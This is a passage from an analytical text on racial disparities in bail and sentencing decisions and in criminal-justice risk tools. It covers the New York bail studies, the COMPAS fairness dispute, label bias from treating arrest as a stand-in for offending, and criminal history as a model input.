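The setting probably matters too. Mandatory minimums give federal prosecutors unusual power over sentences, and the disparity in Wisconsin was in minor cases that federal courts seldom see. The federal study is good evidence that prosecutors' choices lengthened Black men's sentences in that system in those years, but it doesn't show that the gap is the same size in county courts.

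### Bail

At a bail hearing, which in New York City usually lasts a few minutes, the judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, require money, order supervision, or deny bail. The record shows the judge's order and whether the defendant was released. A defendant listed as detained may have been held only because they couldn't pay.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, analyzed 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. In these cases, 76.7% of White defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants were released before trial. A bail judge is supposed to consider only what the defendant would do if released, so the fair comparison is between Black and White defendants who would behave the same way if released. But nobody can observe how the defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved.

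The researchers get around this by using New York's system for assigning judges. A rotating schedule determines who sits in each courtroom on each shift, and defendants appear soon after arrest, so lawyers have little chance to pick a judge. Judges working in the same courthouse at the same times therefore see similar defendants, and differences in their release rates reflect the judges more than the cases. Statistical checks did not contradict this, although the result for Black defendants was fairly close to the usual threshold for concern.

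The first step is to estimate what share of defendants of each race would miss court or be arrested again if judges released everyone. Suppose that among Black defendants released by judges who release 80% of them, 32% miss court or are arrested again, and that for judges who release 90%, the figure is 36%. Extending this linear trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 40%. Suppose the same method gives 30% for White defendants.

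The second step applies those estimates to each judge. In this invented example, one judge sees 100 White and 100 Black defendants.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble if released | 70 | 60 |
| Released from that group | 63 (90%) | 51 (85%) |
| Would miss court or be rearrested if released | 30 | 40 |
| Released from that group | 15 (50%) | 18 (45%) |
| Total released | 78 | 69 |

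The court files show how many people were released and what those people went on to do. The figures 70, 60, 30 and 40 come from the first step. The raw gap is 9 percentage points, but it is 5 points among people who would behave alike. The other 4 points arise because more of the Black defendants would get into trouble.

In the real data, the racial gap between defendants at the same court and time is 6.8 percentage points. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points (62%) remain between people with the same potential for misconduct. About 87% of the judges had such a disparity. Arnold and colleagues found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

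Their measure covers more than deliberate bias. If a judge gives heavy weight to old arrests, and Black defendants have more of them for the same underlying risk, the measure includes the resulting gap. Adjusting for criminal history, type of crime and other recorded facts reduces the 4.2-point gap by only 17%, so longer records are not the main explanation. The measure also treats later arrests as accurate evidence of misconduct, so heavier policing of Black defendants after release would make them look riskier. The main finding held under other definitions of misconduct and other ways of extending the line.

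The size of the gap varies between studies, and one finds the opposite. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* found that Black defendants were 3.6 percentage points more likely than White defendants to have to post money. In the Cook County data, 62% of Black men and 64% of White men got out without paying. Baradaran's *Race, Prediction, and Discretion* examined detention decisions from 1988 to 2006 and concluded that judges detain White defendants more than similar Black defendants. The raw detention rate she cites is higher for Black defendants (44.8%) than for White defendants (33.1%), but she attributes the difference to a higher risk of violent crime.

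Baradaran and the New York team studied different places and periods. Baradaran mainly held the danger of violence equal, while the New York team held equal the risk of any missed court date or new arrest. For New York, the newer estimate is more convincing because the random assignment of judges makes it possible to estimate the risk of defendants who were never released. It does not rule out a different pattern elsewhere.

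### Sentencing

Judges can often choose from a wide range of lawful sentences. A federal conviction for computer fraud, for instance, can bring anything from no prison time to 30 years. The record includes the type and length of the punishment and, in some states, the name of the judge.

*Judging Disparities* (Ash and Marangon, 2024) used criminal case records from Wisconsin, covering about a million cases and 564 judges from 2005 to 2017. Judges incarcerated 48% of Black defendants and 37% of White defendants. Average sentences were 407 days for Black defendants and 253 days for White defendants. To look for racial favoritism, the study compared how Black and White judges in the same court and period treated defendants with the same charges and similar predicted risks of reoffending. Many of these courts use computers to assign cases at random.

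On average, judges did not favor defendants of their own race. If anything, Black judges were harsher on Black defendants, especially judges who heard many cases with Black defendants. Ash and Marangon suggest that these judges may worry about how crime reflects on their group, but other explanations are possible.

This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it leaves much of the 11-point gap in incarceration unexplained. A test that compares Black and White judges cannot detect a bias they share. If every judge in the state added a month to Black defendants' sentences, for example, the test would show no favoritism. Comparing people on the same charges also leaves out the effects of prosecutors' earlier decisions, and Berdejó found the racial gap in plea bargaining in the same Wisconsin records.

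### How a gap passes to the next stage

Each official sees only the cases that the previous one sent on, so a disparity at one stage changes who reaches the next, and small differences can add up. In the invented example below, Black and White arrestees have done the same things, but the rate at each stage is 5% higher for Black arrestees.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
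| Charged | 800 (80%) | 840 (84%) |
| Convicted | 560 (70% of those charged) | 617 (73.5%) |
| Sent to prison | 224 (40% of those convicted) | 259 (42%) |

The gaps are 4, 3.5 and 2 percentage points, and a study of a single stage in one courthouse could easily miss any of them. Together they increase the number of Black people sent to prison by 16%, because each gap is a 5% relative increase and 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 is about 1.16.

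The stages can also affect one another directly. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, cite research showing that time in jail before trial raises the chance of conviction. A racial gap in bail decisions can therefore produce a racial gap in convictions, even if the prosecutor treats everyone alike.

A later stage can also remove a gap that arose at an earlier one. Suppose police arrest 100 White people and 130 Black people, and 80 of the cases in each group are strong. Prosecutors dismiss all the weak cases, 20 White and 50 Black, and win the rest. Each group then has 80 convictions, so the gap in arrests does not appear in convictions.

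Prosecutors applied one standard to everyone, but the police brought them more weak cases against Black people. A researcher who began with the arrests would find that prosecutors dismissed 38% of Black cases and 20% of White cases, and could mistake the difference for leniency toward Black defendants. The 130 arrests stay in the files, so a model that counts prior arrests keeps the racial gap, while one that counts convictions does not.

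It is hard to say how often dismissals offset racial gaps in arrests. In Rehavi and Starr's federal data, prosecutors charged nearly everyone, and conviction rates for comparable Black and White men differed by about one percentage point, so dismissals can't have offset much of any gap in arrests. They could offset more in local courts, where dismissals are more common.

### Selective labels

Bail decisions create a further problem for anyone training a model, because a missed court date or new arrest can enter the record only if the defendant was released from jail. Such outcomes are called selective labels because an earlier decision determines which ones anyone can observe.

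1. The judge sees the case file and also things the file leaves out, such as how the defendant behaves in court.
2. The judge releases some defendants and jails others.
3. Those who got out either return to court or don't, and the record gains an outcome. For those in jail, the outcome stays blank.
4. An analyst trains a model on the cases that have outcomes.
5. The model scores every new defendant, including the kinds of people whom judges have usually jailed.

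Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with gang tattoos, which a judge can see but which don't appear in a model's data. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical files, and 20 of them have gang tattoos. The judge jails those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. A model trained on the 80 learns a risk of 10%. If 12 of the tattooed defendants would also have missed court, the true risk for people with that file is 20%, and releasing all of them would lead to twice as many missing court as the model predicts. Treating the jailed defendants' missing outcomes as "no missed court date" would be worse still, because the people the judge considered most dangerous would then look the safest.

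The error can also differ by race. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard and can tell who is reliable, the Black defendants they release will be unusually reliable. A model trained on released defendants would then underestimate the risk of Black defendants relative to White defendants. As with police stops and the use of force, discrimination at the first decision can bias the later records in the opposite direction.

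Auditors face the same difficulty. To calculate a bail model's false positive rate, they need to know how many of the people it flagged would have stayed out of trouble if released, and the files don't show this for anyone who was jailed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) extend their use of random judge assignment to this problem in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*.

### A simulation of bail decisions in New York

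Kleinberg and colleagues studied whether a model could make better bail decisions than judges. They had data on 758,027 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and analyzed 554,689 of these cases. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only that risk, so the paper uses "crime" to mean a missed court date in its New York results.

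The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. The team trained it on released defendants and tested it on cases not used in training. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

That alone does not prove that the judges misjudged anyone, since they may have been reluctant to jail people. The next comparison separates the two explanations without requiring any missing outcomes. It relies on the fact that if someone whom a judge released would be jailed under a model's recommendation, the result is known, because a person in jail cannot skip court. A guess is needed only when the recommendation is to release someone whom the judge jailed.

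The team therefore started with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of defendants, and had the model jail more of those defendants, starting with the riskiest. They compared the results with those of stricter judges, who saw similar defendants because cases were assigned close to randomly. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The model could achieve the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, and jailing the full 6.6 points more reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. Stricter judges were thus jailing many low-risk people while releasing riskier ones.

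This comparison would overstate the model's performance if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger that isn't recorded in the files. The people they released would then do better than people with similar files released by stricter judges, but they did not.

In the larger simulation, the model ranks everyone, so it releases some people whom judges jailed. The simulation fills in these people's missing outcomes with those of released defendants who had similar files. At the judges' release rate, the model's choices led to about 25% fewer missed court dates. Alternatively, the model could jail about 42% fewer people with no change in missed court dates, lowering the detention rate from 26.4% to 15.4%.

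The guess about missing outcomes is the weakest part, as the tattoo example shows. But most of the reduction in missed court dates comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, which requires no guess. The team also tested a worst case in which, at each level of risk, anyone the model released beyond the share released by the most lenient judges would miss court. They report that the model would still cut missed court dates by 14%, or instead cut the number of people in jail by 19%. The crime and detention rates printed beside those percentages imply smaller reductions, of about 7% and 11%. The two sets of figures can't both be right, but the model does better than the judges under either.

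Another result suggests that judges gain little from information missing from the files. A second model predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Jailing people in the order given by this model worked better than the judges' real decisions, matching the 9.9% reduction while raising the share of defendants jailed by 4.7 percentage points instead of 6.6. So when judges departed from their usual pattern, they added errors on average. This makes the guess about missing outcomes more believable, although some judges may still notice something important in some cases.

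The simulation also depends on two assumptions that better data on defendants would not remove. It assumes that judges would always follow the ranking, which real judges do not, and that their goal should be to prevent missed court dates. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced rearrests by 11%, including rearrests for serious violence. But the files contain nothing on jobs or family, and a judge may have released a risky defendant because three children depended on her.

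The results for race depend on how the model's ranking is used. The table shows four ways of deciding whom to jail, each with the same release rate as the judges'. Black people made up 48.8% of all defendants and Hispanic people 33.2%.

| Rule | Reduction in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
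| Model's ranking, unadjusted | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Model, keeping the judges' racial shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, with equal release rates for each group | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

Without adjustment, the model slightly raised the Black share of the jail population, even though race was not one of its inputs. The paper's statement that an algorithm can reduce racial disparity applies to the adjusted versions, which rank people within their own racial group and limit how many from each group go to jail. Requiring equal release rates reduced the improvement by less than two percentage points. This small reduction is consistent with the finding by Arnold and colleagues that risk explains only part of the racial gap in New York's release rates.

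The team found a similar pattern among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, where "crime" meant either a missed court date or a rearrest. The model could reduce crime by 18.8% at the judges' release rate, or jail 24.5% fewer people without increasing crime. Those data do not identify the judges, so the team could not repeat the comparison between lenient and strict ones. The national figures therefore depend more on the guess about how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

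## Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Bail records contain no outcome for defendants who stayed in jail. For those who were released, they show only whether the person was rearrested, which serves as a proxy for reoffending. A man who steals three cars while on release and is never caught has the same recorded outcome as one who commits no crime.

If police caught the same share of reoffenders in every group, a model trained on rearrest would underestimate everyone's risk but compare the groups fairly. Label bias arises when that share differs between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls it "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". The problem also occurs in medical data, which understate illness among people with poor access to care (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025).

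### Equal offending, unequal arrests

In a hypothetical example, judges release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 30% of each group reoffend. Police catch 60% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Have a new arrest | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |
| Reoffend without an arrest | 120 | 180 |

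A model that fits these records perfectly will rate the first group 1.5 times as risky as the second, although the two groups reoffend equally often. The whole difference comes from the chance of getting caught, which is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second. As with the stop records, testing the model on new cases will not expose the error, because the arrest rates in those cases will also be 18% and 12%.

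Checking calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive it, the outcome occurs equally often in each group. Real models also give different scores to people in the same group, so consider everyone given a 12% chance of rearrest. In the first group, 20% of them reoffend and police catch 60% of those who do, which gives a 12% rearrest rate. In the second group, 30% reoffend and police catch 40%, which also gives 12%. The score is calibrated for rearrest but not for reoffending. A judge who jails everyone who scores above 12% therefore jails members of the first group once their risk of reoffending exceeds 20%, but members of the second only once it exceeds 30%.

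The 60% and 40% are chances of at least one arrest, which depend on how often a person offends. Someone who commits ten offenses, each with a 10% chance of arrest, has a 65% chance of at least one arrest. If the chance per offense is 5%, the chance of at least one arrest falls to 40%. So among frequent offenders, police being twice as likely to make an arrest for each offense could produce a gap close to the one in the example. Among people who offend only once, the same policing would double the rearrest rate.

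### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about racial bias in risk scores began in 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument that scores people from 1 to 10. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked their records for the next two years. They opened with an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and scored 8, which counts as high risk. They compared her with a 41-year-old White man who had convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools and scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

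ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts. It treats every score above 4 as a prediction of recidivism.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
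| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

The false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS flagged, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS missed a larger share of White defendants than of Black defendants.

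Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the right comparison was positive predictive value, shown in the last row. This is the share of flagged people who are later arrested again, and it was similar for both races. The company also found that the scores ranked people about equally well within each race, and other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, defends this side and argues that unequal false positive rates are a poor measure of unfairness.

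According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error left too many people with new arrests in ProPublica's sample, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the positive predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right about the numbers. Four quantities describe how a tool performs in any one group:

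- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who have the outcome, here a new arrest.
- PPV is the positive predictive value.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

Any three of them determine the fourth:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. That is 40% of the 500 people with no new arrest. In the second group, 300 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 180 of them, so it flags 300 people in all, 120 of them wrongly. That is about 17% of the 700 people with no new arrest,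 and both rates match the formula.

When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for calibration at about the same time. In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for White defendants as for Black defendants, the formula would give an FPR of 27% for White defendants, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap therefore follows from the base rates. Chouldechova calculates that closing it while keeping PPV equal would require COMPAS to miss around 70% of Black defendants who are later rearrested, instead of 28%.

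The gap can still do harm, even though it follows from the arithmetic. If a judge added 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a higher score, then among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants. Differences in criminal record are only part of the reason. Among defendants with no later arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

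### What both sides counted

ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It took this approach from Northpointe, whose validation study counted arrests that led to a charge. The count included misdemeanors as minor as driving with an expired license. Every false positive in the dispute was someone with no new recorded arrest, and some of those people had probably reoffended without getting caught. The base rates of 51% and 39% that explain the gap are also arrest rates.

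Chouldechova herself noted that police fail to identify many offenders, and warned that tests of fairness could be misleading if police caught offenders in one group more often than those in the other.

The point remains in dispute. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. They cite survey data in which Black people are an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offenses. They also find that recorded recidivism in the COMPAS data differs by 12 to 19 percentage points between otherwise similar Black and White defendants, which they see as a strong sign of bias in arrests. The drug figures are good evidence of a difference in enforcement, but the recidivism gap is weaker evidence because the data include only a few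 facts about each defendant. Differences in income, work or neighborhood could produce the gap even if police caught Black and White offenders at the same rate.

### How much hidden offending would overturn the findings

Researchers can calculate how many reoffenders police would have to have missed for a conclusion to change, even though nobody can count the actual number. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS and for data from Pennsylvania in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*.

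They write Y for the recorded outcome, which is 1 if a person has a new arrest and 0 otherwise, and Y* for the true outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends. People who reoffend without an arrest are "hidden recidivists". The parameter α (alpha) is their share of the whole group:

α = E[Y*] − E[Y] = α₀ + α₁

E is the average over the group. α₀ covers the hidden recidivists whom the tool rated low risk, and α₁ covers those it rated high risk. If 39% of White defendants are rearrested but 44% reoffend, α is 0.05.

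Fogliato and colleagues assume that police arrest nobody who is innocent and, in the simplest version of their model, that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants. They call both assumptions implausible and make them mainly to keep the mathematics short. The second is more reasonable if α stands for the extra hidden offending among White defendants compared with Black defendants. In the invented example above, hidden recidivists are 12% of one group and 18% of the other, so α would be 0.06.

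One use of the model is to test the idea that COMPAS's unequal error rates are only a by-product of unequal reoffending. Setting α to 0.12 makes the reoffending rates equal at 51%, by adding about 294 hidden recidivists to the White group. The effect on the error rates depends on how COMPAS scored those people. Applying the model's formulas to ProPublica's counts gives these results:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
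|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if all hidden recidivists had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, if COMPAS flagged them as often as known recidivists | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, if all of them had higher scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |

Both error gaps remain in all of these cases. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants, and that difference remains whatever the true rate of reoffending. If the two groups actually reoffended at the same rate, a difference in base rates could no longer justify it. In the last two rows, COMPAS also fails Northpointe's own test, because higher-scoring White defendants would be much more likely to reoffend than higher-scoring Black defendants.

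The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is more sensitive to hidden recidivism. If hidden recidivists make up 4% of White defendants, roughly 100 people, the scores can fail a standard statistical test of calibration, depending on which defendants they are. At 7%, roughly 170 people, the scores fail regardless of which defendants they are. Another test, which compares the races at each score, can fail with only 20 hidden recidivists if all of them scored 8. If the number of hidden recidivists at each score is limited to a tenth of the number with a new arrest, that test can fail with 30.

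Conclusions about accuracy are also fragile. Accuracy is often measured as the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist, and for COMPAS this was about 0.69 for each race. With α at 0.12, the true figure for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84.

Pennsylvania's Commission on Sentencing had reported that its risk tool appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built their own from the commission's data on people sentenced from 2004 to 2006. It also appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk, because they had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score. In the model, the apparent overestimate could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being arrested. Police would have to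 miss only 6.9% of White reoffenders, which corresponds to an α of about 0.03. If α were above 0.13, the tool could instead be underestimating White offenders' risk.

The state's next step could depend on whether police miss slightly more White reoffenders. Recalibrating the tool to match arrests would lower White offenders' scores and widen the racial gap. If police do miss more White reoffenders, the original scores were accurate and recalibrating would make them too low.

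These thresholds show how little hidden offending would produce a failed test, but they don't measure how much there is. The figures of 20 and 30 people are worst cases, and the team concedes that real hidden recidivists are probably spread across the scores. A failed test also shows only that a difference is detectable, and the difference may still be small. The team tried to use the COMPAS data to estimate what share of reoffenders police missed. One method suggested 12 to 18% of White reoffenders and 7 to 12% of Black reoffenders, but the team attributed this result to unrealistic assumptions and models that predicted poorly.

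Police arrest a smaller share of Black than White suspects in robberies and assaults. If that pattern applied to reoffending in general, COMPAS would underestimate Black defendants' risk. But recorded recidivism also includes drug possession and driving offenses, for which arrests probably overstate Black defendants' offending relative to White defendants', and nobody has established the net effect.

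### The case for using arrests anyway

There are serious arguments for using arrests as a measure of offending, and the best evidence for them comes from victims. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), the Bureau of Justice Statistics compared arrests for violent crimes other than murder with a national survey in which victims described their attackers.

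| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| US residents | 12.5% | 60.4% | 18.3% |
| Offenders, as victims described them | 28.9% | 52.2% | 14.2% |
| Offenders in incidents reported to police | 34.9% | 48.3% | 12.6% |
| People arrested | 33.0% | 45.9% | 17.6% |

The police have no influence on the survey results in the second row, which are therefore strong evidence that the high Black share of arrests for violence is not mainly a product of enforcement. The results also contradict Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's statement that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, since the survey is such evidence for violent crime.

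The match is not exact, though. Arrests were about 1.3 times as common for Black people as for White people relative to the offenders whom victims described, but almost equally common relative to offenders in reported incidents. These ratios are rough, and sampling error could explain the difference between 28.9% and 33.0%. But they suggest that any distortion arises when victims decide whether to call the police. Fogliato and colleagues' study of violent arrests cites evidence that fits this explanation, namely that people report crimes against Black victims more often. A model trained on rearrest would still treat the difference in arrests as a difference in risk.

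The comparison is less reassuring for Hispanic people, who made up 17.6% of arrests but 12.6% of offenders in reported incidents. Some of that gap may exist because victims often can't tell whether an attacker is Hispanic. The survey also doesn't cover crimes without a victim to interview. Nor can it show that two individuals face the same chance of arrest, and that chance varies widely by place.

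A second defense is to train and test models only on arrests for violence. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that these arrests may not be substantially biased by race. Excluding drug and traffic enforcement improves the label but leaves other errors. Suppose two White men each have a 20% chance of committing a violent crime that police learn about. One would commit rape, for which police arrest 27% of White offenders in the data from 16 states, and the other aggravated assault, for which they arrest 62%. A model trained on arrests would put their risks at about 5% and 12%. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such models could lead officials to treat sex offenders too leniently.

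Violent rearrests are also rare, so models have fewer examples to train on. ProPublica's data included only 652 among 4,020 defendants. Only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. With this narrower outcome, COMPAS still wrongly flagged Black defendants for violence about twice as often as White defendants.

Self-reported offending provides another check on arrest data, and the only direct one for crimes such as drug use. *The Code of the Street Fights Back!* uses a common delinquency questionnaire and notes that its results agree with official measures of crime. This agreement is evidence that arrests carry information about behavior, but it doesn't rule out label bias. In the invented example, everyone in both groups who had a new arrest had reoffended, and the model's estimate of the two groups' relative risk was still wrong.

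Self-reports also show how much offending official records miss. The review *Measuring Outcomes in Evaluations of Interventions to Prevent Youth Crime and Violence* says these records capture only a small part of youth crime, and cites a UK study in which far more young people admitted violence than police files suggested. Holloway, Irgens and colleagues (2024), in *Youth recidivism*, note that researchers routinely treat new court contact as a sign of continued delinquency but have seldom compared it with what young people say they did.

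Self-reports also contain errors because people conceal, exaggerate and forget offenses, according to *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*. The evidence of accuracy that the paper cites is for White males. If candor differs by race, comparing self-reports with arrests could falsely indicate label bias or miss real bias. Much of the research also covers teenagers in a few places, while courts mostly use risk scores for adults.

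The last defense is that Black and White defendants may reoffend at different rates, but that the conditions in which they live explain the difference. Homicide deaths are the clearest evidence because they are counted whether or not police arrest anyone. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* reports that in 2022 the homicide rate among Black males was at least 2.5 times the rate among males of any other racial or ethnic group. It links such differences to concentrated poverty, unstable housing and weak local economies. *Community correlates of change*, a study of shootings, describes one possible mechanism, in which deprivation and frequent moves weaken the ties that let neighbors keep order informally. In an earlier government analysis that Beck cites, Black and White people at the same level of poverty were about equally likely to be victims of violence.

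These figures count victims, but most violence is between people of the same race, so they probably reflect a difference in offending too. Better records therefore probably would not eliminate every racial gap in risk. But the figures do not show that the 12-point gap in Broward County reflected a real difference in reoffending, because that gap is among people police had already arrested, mostly for less serious crimes than homicide. If police arrest Black people on weaker suspicion, Black arrestees could be no more likely to reoffend than White arrestees, even where violence is more common in Black neighborhoods.

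## Prior record and neighborhood as inputs to a model

Many risk tools count prior arrests, which are an imperfect measure of offending. Suppose two people each have three prior arrests, but one lives where 30% of offenses lead to an arrest and the other where 15% do. On average, three arrests imply about 10 offenses for the first person (3 ÷ 0.30) and about 20 for the second (3 ÷ 0.15), even though their arrest counts are the same.

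The two people would also have different records if their conduct were the same. With 20 offenses each, the first would have about six arrests and the second about three. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this kind of error in an input "feature bias", as distinct from label bias.

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) includes a simple scoring system for prisoners that shows how a difference in arrests alone can change a prediction. It adds two points for five or more prior arrests, two for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one for any prior misdemeanor arrest. It subtracts one point for having no prior arrests and one for release at 40 or older. Anyone with more than one point is predicted to be rearrested. Suppose two people have done the same things and are both released at 30, each with a prior misdemeanor arrest, but one has six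 prior arrests and the other has three. The first gets three points and is predicted to be rearrested, while the second gets one point and is not. More elaborate methods would not necessarily avoid this problem, since they use the same records. They were also hardly more accurate. Given one person who was later rearrested and one who was not, the best of them ranked the first higher 73% of the time, compared with 72% for the points system.

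Feature bias can lead a model to underestimate or overestimate a group's past offending. In Michigan, the arrest rate for simple assault is 20% in Detroit and 43% elsewhere. At those rates, three arrests imply about 15 assaults in Detroit and 7 in the rest of the state, so a model that counts arrests would underestimate the past violence of people in Detroit, many of whom are Black. An overestimate is more likely for minor offenses, which Fogliato and colleagues note make up most arrests in existing data.

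A person with no arrests can still have a score that reflects local policing, because COMPAS uses arrests of friends and family as an input. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019) lists both this input and prior arrests as measures that mean different things in different communities.

### What remains after race is removed

These inputs do not include race, but together they can provide much of the same information. In this invented example, half of the defendants are Black and half are White.

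| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the north of the city | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| First arrest before age 18 | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |

A defendant from the north of the city has a 75% chance of being Black. If the three facts are independent within each race, a defendant for whom all three are true is 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 times as likely to be Black as White, a 90% chance. Real inputs overlap, since people first arrested young have had more time to be arrested again, so together they would reveal somewhat less about race. The model gives weight to each fact that predicts rearrest, and because these facts are more often true of Black defendants, they score higher even if the model never infers anyone's race.

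Deleting the race field may therefore change little. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) compares models with and without race, using criminal history, current age and age at first arrest as the other inputs. Adding race lowered the share of people that logistic regression misclassified from 33.0% to 32.8%. Of the three other methods, two improved by a similar amount and one got worse. For violent recidivism, the differences were also under half a percentage point. However, two equally accurate models can still flag different people.

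### Criminal history and the racial gap in scores

In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) measured how much criminal history contributes to a racial gap in scores. They studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them. The PCRA does not include race. Its 15 items are worth a total of 18 points, and nine of those points are for criminal history. Lowenkamp works for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the tool.

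In a sample of 33,074 offenders, each Black offender was matched with a White offender of the same sex, age and type of offense. Black offenders scored an average of 7.37 and White offenders 6.23. Criminal history accounts for 66% of that gap, and education and employment for another 28%. The number of prior arrests alone accounts for about 28% of the whole gap. Matching hides part of the difference that officers see in practice. Without it, the gap is 1.9 points instead of 1.1, and criminal history accounts for 73% of it.

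Criminal history predicted future arrests slightly better for White offenders. It ranked a White offender who was later arrested above one who wasn't 73% of the time, compared with 69% for Black offenders. For violent arrests, the figures were 75% and 71%, a difference that did not meet the study's strict test of statistical significance. The full PCRA score had a similar meaning for both races, as the share of people later arrested shows:

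| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, White | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The legal scholar Harcourt argued that criminal history has become a "proxy for race". Skeem and Lowenkamp reject this. Under their definition, criminal history would be a proxy only if race were the dominant predictor, but criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did (correlations of 0.21 and 0.05, respectively). They instead call criminal history a mediator, a variable through which race is linked to later arrest, and estimate that it accounts for 76% of the association between race and violent arrest.

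That result addresses a narrower question than the one Harcourt's critics and supporters mostly care about. If police caught a larger share of Black people's offenses both before and after the assessment, criminal history would still be a mediator, because the same policing would raise the number of recorded offenses in both periods. Baradaran also denies that prior record is a proxy for race, arguing that judges gave it more weight when deciding whether to detain White defendants. But she concedes in a footnote that biased arrests and charges may lengthen Black defendants' records, more so for drug crimes than for violence.

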